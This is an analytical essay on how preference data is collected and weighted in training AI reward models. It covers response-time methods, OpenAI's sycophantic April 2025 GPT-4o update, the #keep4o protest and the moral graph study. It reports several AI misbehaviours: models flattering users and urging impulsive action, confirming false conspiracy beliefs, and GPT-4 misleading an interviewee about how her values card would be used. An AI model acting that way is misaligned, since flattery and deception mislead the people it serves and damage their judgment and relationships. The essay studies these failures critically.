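Some developers had already asked raters how much better an answer was, using labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers used these labels. For its language model Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the label was stronger, adding 3 points for the strongest label and none for the weakest. The HelpSteer2 dataset's creators gave the strongest labels three times the weight of the weakest. Both teams chose their numbers by hand, without evidence that a "significantly better" answer is worth three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

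Afsharrad and colleagues let the reward model learn where one label ends and the next begins. If the boundaries for "slightly better" are 0.5 and 1.2, for example, the model predicts that raters will use that label most often when the gap in scores falls between them. On new data, its predictions were within one level of the rater's label about 85% of the time. The boundaries are estimated from data rather than picked by hand, but they are the same for all raters, so the model can't correct for those who use strong labels more freely than others. Hand-picked numbers are also still in use. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the steps between labels as equal by default.

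*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters which of two preferences is stronger. A rater could say that correcting the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling, without naming a sum of money. The answer is ordinal, but it compares improvements on different prompts, so Whitfill and Slocum's proof doesn't rule out this method. The method still performed well in tests with simulated mistakes, including mistakes concentrated on preferences of similar strength. However, even if the medical correction matters more than any one spelling correction, it may not matter more than fifty of them together, and this comparison doesn't settle that.

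Developers could also learn more from ordinary choices if they knew which ones came from the same person. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split between two groups with strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain mathematical conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people the population contains. Developers could then choose what to aim for, such as avoiding answers that please half the users and upset the rest.

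*ResponseRank* (2025) uses indirect signs of how strong a preference is, such as how much raters agree or how long they take to choose. The method ranks several comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. When the researchers replaced these signs with random numbers, performance fell sharply as the rankings got longer. They therefore ranked only two comparisons at a time when using response times, which they expected to be noisy.

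## Response time as a measure of preference strength

Response time, unlike willingness to pay, requires no extra question, since a website can record how long each choice takes. People usually decide faster when they see a bigger difference between the options. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites evidence for this going back to a 1937 study of favourite colours. People recognise a clear preference quickly, but when they are nearly indifferent they keep looking for a difference that is hardly there, so they tend to spend longest on the choices that matter least to them.

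### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain this pattern with the *drift-diffusion model*, which describes a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence:

1. A person comparing answers A and B starts at zero, with no evidence either way.
2. Evidence for A moves the total up and evidence for B moves it down, with a lot of random noise.
3. On average, the total drifts towards the answer the person prefers, at a speed v equal to the difference in value between the two.
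4. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary b, and B if it reaches −b first.

A larger difference in value means a faster drift and so a quicker choice. A larger b describes a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence. The probability of choosing A and the mean decision time are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so for strong preferences the mean time is close to b/v, and doubling the strength roughly halves the time. When b is 0.5, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with v as the gap in scores. The table uses b = 0.5 and measures time in minutes.

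| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the preferred answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 0.25 (15 seconds) |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 (14 seconds) |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 (9 seconds) |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.05 (3 seconds) |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 0.03 (2 seconds) |

Telling a preference strength of 10 from one of 15 would take tens of thousands of choices, but only a few dozen response times if the model is right. Response times are less useful for weak preferences. As strength rises from 0 to 1, the mean response time falls by only a second, while the rate of choosing the preferred option rises from 50% to 73%. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add the most information when preferences are strong.

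### Recovering the average preference of anonymous raters

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A by 3 and 40% preferred B by 10. A won 57% of the choices, although B was better by 2.2 on average. If 100 such raters behaved as the model predicts, about 24 would have chosen B within three seconds and only about 6 would have chosen A, though by the end more would have chosen A.

Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors derive a test that lets an analyst conclude that A is better on average only if, at every moment, at least as many people have chosen A as B so far. The test assumes that stronger preferences produce faster choices by the same rule for everyone, but the analyst doesn't need to know the exact rule. Here A fails the test, which doesn't prove that B is better but gives a developer reason not to rely on the 57%.

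With stronger assumptions, Echenique and colleagues can estimate the average itself, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. They turn every choice into a number and take the mean:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if rater i chose A and −1 if the rater chose B, and the weight $w_b(t_i)$ is larger for faster choices. When b is 0.5, a choice made in 3 seconds counts as about 8, one made in 9 seconds as 1.4 and one made in 15 seconds as 0.3. A single response time is a poor guide to one person's preference, because noise makes some choices slow even when the preference is strong, and some fast even when it is weak. But Echenique and colleagues prove that with these weights the errors cancel out on average, whatever mix of preferences the population has. In the example, the estimate would approach −2.2, correctly favouring B.

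The method also estimates b from the fastest choices. These happen when noise pushes the total to a boundary almost at once, so the rarer they are, the further apart the boundaries must be. To handle many answers, Echenique and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features and assume that its value to a person is a weighted sum of those features. With unlimited data, the method finds the answer with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1. Choices alone couldn't guarantee a distortion below about 5 in the case described earlier.

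This result depends on everyone having the same boundary. Suppose Hana and Viktor both prefer an answer by 3, but Hana's boundary is 0.5 and Viktor's is 1. Hana takes 9 seconds on average and Viktor takes 20, which is longer than someone with Hana's boundary would take with no preference at all. Anyone who assumed they had the same boundary would conclude that Viktor hardly cares. Echenique and colleagues show that when boundaries differ, their estimate of b approaches the lowest one in the population, so everyone's response times are interpreted as if they were as incautious as the least cautious raters. They suggest estimating separate boundaries for observable groups, such as people using different interfaces, but this wouldn't help with two raters who differ only in temperament.

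The model also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. An expert who sees at a glance which answer is better will have a faster drift than a beginner who cares just as much. Response times therefore don't overcome Robbins's objection to comparing people's gains, because the comparison relies on assuming that everyone has the same boundary and noise.

### Tests on simulated and real choices

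Echenique and colleagues first tested their method on simulated raters who followed the drift-diffusion model, as the method assumes. As the number of raters grew, the error of their estimate kept falling, while the error of a Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling. Their method performed only moderately worse when b had to be estimated than when it was known.

They also used an existing dataset of 13,793 choices by 98 people. Each choice was between a smaller reward that day and a larger one a day to a year later. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared about money and about waiting, then averaged these estimates to get a target. They tested how close each method could come to this target from a sample of anonymous choices.

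They measured closeness by cosine similarity, where 1 means that an estimate gives money and waiting the same relative importance as the target. With 5,000 choices, the method using response times reached about 0.998, while the Bradley–Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These figures correspond to angles of about 4 degrees from the target with response times and 6 or 7 degrees without them. Response times therefore improved the estimate, but choices alone already came close. The target was based on how consistently each person chose, so the test can't show whether consistent people really had more at stake.

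Response times could also help a reward model adapt to one new person, which doesn't require adding up different people's preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simplified model that infers someone's preferences from examples of their choices. They prove that with choices alone, the model can keep making errors about some people however many examples it is given, and that adding response times can remove these errors. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends learning from response times to the neural networks that developers use as reward models. Its method is designed so that small errors in modelling the times don't bias the scores.

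### Comparing times within one rater's answers

Echenique and colleagues write that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, but at least one dataset, MultiPref, records how long raters spent on each comparison. *ResponseRank* uses it to test a method that assumes much less about how response speed is related to preference strength.

ResponseRank compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one rater about texts of similar length. Suppose Hana judges two pairs of answers in 4 and 9 seconds and Viktor judges two others in 20 and 40. Ranking all four by speed would make both of Viktor's preferences appear weaker than both of Hana's. ResponseRank would instead treat Hana's first preference as stronger than her second and Viktor's first as stronger than his second, without comparing the two people. It also uses only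 the order of the times, so one extremely slow answer, perhaps because the rater took a break, can't distort the result much.

The reward model then learns to reproduce these rankings. A dummy comparison with a gap of zero comes last in every ranking, which teaches the model to score the preferred answer higher in every comparison. If a group contains only one comparison, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

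In simulations where groups of raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training, which ignores response times. The gain was smallest when the simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model, because their times were noisier. In that case, with all the data, the reward model predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when the researchers ranked everyone's times together without allowing for individual speed.

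The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, which contains four judgments of each pair of answers, drawn from 227 raters in total. The table shows the models' scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test of how well reward models pick out good answers.

| Signal of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random numbers | 47.7 |
| Rater's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
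| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than random numbers, and both produced a worse model than ordinary training did. Agreement among raters produced the 3-point gain, but measuring it requires several people to judge each pair. Raters can also agree completely about something trivial, as in the spelling-mistake example.

MultiPref was a difficult dataset for testing response times because the recorded times cover more than choosing between answers. Raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and give reasons. The researchers think that times from simpler tasks might work better. RewardBench 2 measures whether a model recognises good answers, so response times could reflect how much individual raters care without improving the score. Still, a developer who wants a better reward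 model can't assume that existing time records will help.

### Other reasons for being fast or slow

Response time carries information outside the laboratory. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite evidence that journal editors take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality, and that people who answer an online survey faster approve more strongly of their answer. But they also warn that some choices are easier than others. Anyone choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar will take the dollar at once. Choosing between Paris and Rome takes longer, though the choice may matter much more. A quick choice, like agreement among raters, can therefore be about something trivial.

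Reading time causes a similar problem. Within each MultiPref rater's answers, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among the four raters. If reading two answers takes about a minute, give or take ten seconds, the difference between a 3-second and a 9-second decision is easy to miss. Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract reading time if it is the same for everyone. They also suggest treating length as one of the features that affect a choice, but leave reading times that vary from person to person for future work.

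Benkert and colleagues suggest correcting for individual speed by timing everyone on a baseline question and comparing their later response times with it. This would help with someone who always clicks slowly, but not if two groups answered the baseline equally fast and one found the main question more confusing, perhaps because its members were reading in a second language.

Careless raters cause more trouble, because the fastest answers get the most weight. In the example with b = 0.5, a click after half a second counts as 58. If five of A's 60 supporters clicked that fast, A would win, despite the 40 people who preferred B by 10. A developer could discard answers that are too fast for anyone to have read the text, but a rater could wait just long enough to avoid this. If people knew that speed gave them influence, they would have a reason to click quickly, and unlike voters in quadratic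 voting, they wouldn't have to spend credits to gain that influence.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters' answers lean in particular directions. Removing these raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A large sample would not remove this bias, though it would cancel out purely random clicks if the website shuffled the order of the answers. If inconsistent raters are also fast, a method based on response times would make the bias worse.

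### Snap reactions and considered judgments

Suppose one rater dislikes the curt tone of a medical answer and rejects it in three seconds. Another spends four minutes checking the politer answer and finds that its dose could kill the patient. The estimator would give the first rater's choice a weight of about 8 and the second's almost none. In the earlier two-self model of social media users, this appears to favour the impulsive self over the reflective one.

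The best reply is that a fast choice can still be a considered one. A doctor who has seen the same error many times may reject the dangerous answer immediately because she thought it through years ago. Hume's calm passions could also produce fast choices, since a settled principle may leave little to decide. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) points out that response time also depends on how easily people can tell the options apart, so it is often unwarranted to treat fast choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate. Psychologists have often done this, for instance when arguing that people are naturally cooperative. In the paper's experiment on altruism, people took longest where its model predicted that they would be indifferent. A fast choice may therefore reflect a clear preference, however the person arrived at it.

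This reply works when both raters can see what matters as soon as they start to compare the answers, but the rater who checked the dose could not. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, whereas she had almost none for four minutes and then decisive evidence all at once. Under the model, her long response time would count as indifference, when it actually reflects how well the error was hidden. Giving more weight to fast choices would then train a language model to avoid obvious faults while neglecting those that take work to find.

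A developer could ask raters to check both answers first and time only the final choice. That would avoid penalizing careful reading, but most raters would already have made up their minds before the timer started, so the time would mainly measure how quickly they can click.

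## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

In 2025 OpenAI twice had to decide how much ChatGPT users' reactions should count. Users can tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below an answer, and they often do so before they have acted on the advice or found out whether it was right. In April OpenAI used these taps as an extra signal in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In August the company removed GPT-4o altogether, but some users protested so strongly that it brought the model back.

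### How approval came to outweigh honesty

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update with several reward signals. Some signals track whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down taps, changed the model's memory of past chats, and used more recent training data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery).

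The company gave no weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a user-approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

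A developer who gives approval a weight of 20% sees no problem, because the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. If a second change that also favours agreeable answers takes another 20% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, although each change was harmless alone.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. The episode therefore can't show how much damage the thumbs data would have done without the other changes.

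The company still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can easily spot code that doesn't run or an answer that ignores their question. The company learns much less from a thumbs-up for advice about a restaurant, since the user won't know for months whether the advice was good.

### Why the tests with users missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The users who got it seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted their reactions over the testers' concerns, which it later called "the wrong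 call".

The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people used the model. The new training signal rewarded the same kinds of reaction, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass whether or not its advice had improved. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided to change the model's written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The withdrawn model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user may enjoy one compliment but dislike a chatbot that compliments everything, and a rating of a single answer can't capture that dislike.

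In its first statement on the fault, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It later said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch flattery that people grow tired of, but it would do less about flattery they continue to enjoy.

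### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people. To measure how common such advice is, they first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

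The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict like those on Reddit and read an answer that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with flattery, on scales from 1 to 7.

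| | First imagined conflict study (804 people) | Second imagined conflict study (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the flattering advice more highly, and it made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Making the answer sound warmer or more mechanical had no significant effect on how right people felt they were, and neither did telling them that a human had written it.

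Rated quality differed by only about half a point in the real conversations. But training can turn a small, consistent advantage into a large difference in behaviour, as in the earlier example of a 57% majority.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral answer, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. No community had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions, which may differ from what they did afterwards.

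*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. The longest of its five studies split 1,364 Americans into four groups, which had a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

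People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it from the start, and increasingly so over the three weeks, even though it remembered nothing from earlier sessions. They did not feel more understood by other people or become more open to being wrong. By the end they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others. They were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. These effects are small, but they appeared after only three weeks.

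In a shorter study of 1,099 people by the same team, those who had one flattering conversation blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who had a neutral conversation. This fits the suspicion that criticism accounts for part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found.

In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. A company that gave everyone the most popular version would be giving the flattering chatbot to the 45% who preferred another one.

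### Thumbs-up ratings before and after people act

These participants were taking part in experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real ratings of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for conversations that might weaken people's own judgment in one of three ways:

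- The user might come to believe something false, for instance because Claude confirms that strangers are plotting against them.
- The user lets Claude make a moral judgment for them, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- The user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by asking for a complete script of messages to an ex-partner.

The researchers calculated what share of the ratings for each kind were thumbs-up and compared it with the share across all rated conversations. All three had above-average shares, and the pattern held across different subjects.

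Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Where users had let Claude distort their moral judgments or personal actions, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and came back saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But where users had adopted a false belief, the share was still above average. These users were more likely to thank Claude for opening their eyes, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

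The low ratings after people acted partly result from the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by the regret users expressed. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was happy with the result probably wouldn't have counted as harmed. The finding therefore doesn't show that people usually regret taking a chatbot's advice. It does suggest that a later rating would help when users have since recognised the harm. A developer who asked again a week after someone had sent a message might hear about the regret, but someone who still believed in the conspiracy would give another thumbs-up.

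The ratings have other limits. Each covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky answer. Users who choose to leave a rating may also differ from other users. Serious cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers of this kind, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The picked answers were neither much more nor much less likely to weaken the user's judgment. On this test, the reward model did not favour such answers, as users' raw ratings did, but it offered little protection against them either.

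### The removal, the protest and the retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that filled Reddit. Some people had lost a tool they relied on at work, and others felt they had lost a companion. The writer of one post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

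Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. The protesters were not asking for the flattering April version, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

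The dispute continued because ChatGPT sometimes switched emotional or sensitive conversations to another model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed the switching in September. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier protest had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust their warmth. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

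Wu found that posts with the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August. OpenAI had given in to the smaller August protest, but it didn't give in to this one. Campaigners were still active eight months later. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a new proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could keep running it themselves. Developers can still use versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

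### Counting users and counting posts

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) objected that OpenAI had calculated the 0.1% from about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. If only 5% of users could choose it, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. The campaign also argued that switching conversations to other models had pushed people away from GPT-4o.

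The share of users who choose a model doesn't show how much they would lose without it, which is Dahl's problem of the intense minority again. Suppose each GPT-4o user lost a thousand times as much from its retirement as each other user gained from OpenAI being free to concentrate on newer models. If there were 999 other users for every GPT-4o user, the total gains and losses would be about equal.

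The protest's size is no better a measure of that loss. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 and found that they came from only 381 accounts, about four posts per account. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August and March, almost ten per account. Neither study includes people who missed GPT-4o but didn't post about it.

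Two researchers read and coded all the posts in Lai's study. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. One user wrote that without GPT-4o, a companion called Rui was no longer Rui. Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Most posts, 59%, fitted none of the study's categories.

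Lai then used lists of words and phrases to test whether losing a choice had turned private grief into demands for rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%, but that was only 16 of 31 posts. Talk of friendship and betrayal did not increase significantly in the same way.

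Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had treated people, which fits Hume's view that opposition makes a passion more violent. Campaigners also say that Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal and said in October that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI then gave 15 days' notice. In Wu's larger collection, 46% of the posts that made a demand asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to the model. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and has so far checked only some of the results. A user can be furious about a broken promise and only slightly prefer GPT-4o to its successor, so the anger in a post is a poor measure of how strongly that user prefers the model.

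The campaign's press release cites Lai's figures as proof that taking away people's choice makes them twice as likely to join the resistance. But every post in the study already carried the campaign's hashtag, so the figures can't show why people joined. The release also claims that Lai established a "neurological" form of bereavement, although the study examined only posts.

The campaign's survey of 604 users is more relevant to what they lost. In it, 75% said GPT-4o had increased their connections with other people, and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used it to cope with a disability or similar difficulty, 47% said their therapist saw this as positive. These answers contradict the idea that most campaigners were isolated and harmed. However, people who regretted using GPT-4o had little reason to take part in a survey run by the campaign.

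### A real loss or a dependence that the model encouraged?

On one reading of the protest, a small group lost something that mattered greatly to them, while most people hardly noticed. Many in that group had spent months learning how to work with GPT-4o, and some relied on it to manage a disability. They knew their own needs better than OpenAI did, and they had tried the replacement. On this view, the 0.1% figure is a reason to look more closely at the people affected.

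The other reading is that GPT-4o had created the need it was meeting. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The experiments show how such reliance could develop, since flattery makes people trust a chatbot more and want to return to it. If the protest came from this process, giving it weight would reward a model for making people need it. This resembles the worry about adaptive preferences, where people stop wanting what they can't have, except that here people may have come to want what a product kept giving them.

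Both readings could be true of the same person, since a dependence can be harmful and still painful to lose, especially at two weeks' notice. The second reading also doesn't excuse OpenAI. Dworkin's Louis cultivated his own taste for claret, but campaigners point out that OpenAI promoted GPT-4o as a warm companion. If the company encouraged the attachment, it had more responsibility for how the attachment ended, whether or not it should have kept the model.

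A common complaint was that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later models in 14 emotional scenarios, such as grief and panic attacks. A language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 versus 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 versus 9.70).

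The result is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but users may still have noticed a real difference. Scripted conversations leave out months of shared habits and jokes, GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, and the researchers used their own scoring tool.

Researchers could learn more by asking the campaigners to compare GPT-4o with a newer model without knowing which was which. If they couldn't tell the two apart, or liked the newer one as much, their sense of loss would seem to come from the name, the history or OpenAI's conduct. If they still preferred GPT-4o, researchers could offer them a third version that had the same warmth and humour but disagreed with them when they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and flattery separately, so such a version should be possible. People who were happy with it would have been missing GPT-4o's style. If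 people were happy only with the flattering version, that would be evidence for the second reading.

Asking people to pay for GPT-4o wouldn't show whether they benefit from it or have become dependent on it. The campaign called on its supporters to cancel their subscriptions on 13 February. Cancelling is a stronger sign of preference than a post because it means giving up the rest of ChatGPT. But a person who has become dependent on GPT-4o may be as willing to cancel as one who benefits from it.

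The best evidence would come from randomly giving some of the people who want GPT-4o continued access and following everyone for several months. If those without it were still sleeping worse, working less well and seeing less of their friends after the first weeks, they would have lost something valuable. If they recovered and ended up better off than those who kept it, that would suggest they had been dependent on it. Researchers would have to measure these outcomes directly as well as ask people whether they still wanted the model back, because someone who no longer misses GPT-4o after six months may have overcome a dependence or may have got used to managing without something that helped.

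## Asking people which values are wiser: the moral graph experiment

A person who wants GPT-4o back today might be glad a year from now that it is gone, and OpenAI would have to decide which wish to respect. An old answer in philosophy is to follow what the person would want with full information and time to think. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to get closer to such considered wishes. They asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should pay attention to in difficult conversations, and then to judge which of one another's values were wiser.

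### What people would want if they knew more

Efforts to align AI with human values tend to treat people's preferences as expressing those values. As Li notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), philosophers increasingly see problems with this assumption. A preference may rest on a false belief, for example. The philosopher Richard Brandt (1979) proposed a test for such cases. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. If a smoker still wanted cigarettes after doing this, Brandt would count the desire as rational.

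Peter Railton (1986) asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, however strong the craving for milk.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity in 2004. Under his proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, a very powerful AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Strength of preference would still count, and Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Dahl's intense minority could therefore prevail, but only if its preference would still be intense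 after reflection.

But nobody can interview the informed Lonnie, and Klingefjord and colleagues object that Yudkowsky's AI would have to guess people's wishes from their behaviour. They instead ask ordinary people the smaller question of whether someone who moves from one value to another has become wiser.

### From a slogan to a card

Surveys usually ask for considered judgment with a single question about importance, but in Cavaillé and colleagues' test that question added little to plain ratings. Klingefjord and colleagues used an interview. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as something a person looks for when choosing and cares about as more than a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

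Participants chose one of three requests that ChatGPT might receive. These came from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should respond. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule protected, asked for a story from their own lives, or asked about someone they admired. It summed up the result on a *values card*, which lists what to pay attention to, and 97% of participants reached this step.

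The researchers published one interview about abortion in full. The participant first wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. In an automated rating, this scored as the most ideological first reply to the question. Asked about a hard decision of her own, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been scared and worried and hadn't fully considered the outcome. Her faith had since matured, and consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions.

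GPT-4 showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it, but only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. This was misleading, since the researchers were collecting values for a model that everyone would share. When the interview ended, the card still didn't include her condition.

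The subject also changed during the interview. Her first reply was about the baby, who she believes has a soul and feels pain, while the card is about the girl's faith. Klingefjord and colleagues think slogans often hide a more personal value that opponents can share, and people who will never agree about abortion may well agree on how to talk to a frightened girl. But if the unborn child does have a claim to life, a question the interview didn't cover, that claim matters even when someone expresses it as a slogan.

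### From cards to a graph

GPT-4 next wrote short stories about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another. In one story, a parent who had focused on discipline came to see that sparking a child's curiosity achieved the same thing better. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. The new value was supposed to clarify what had mattered about the old one, or balance it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needed the old one. A change of focus alone didn't count.

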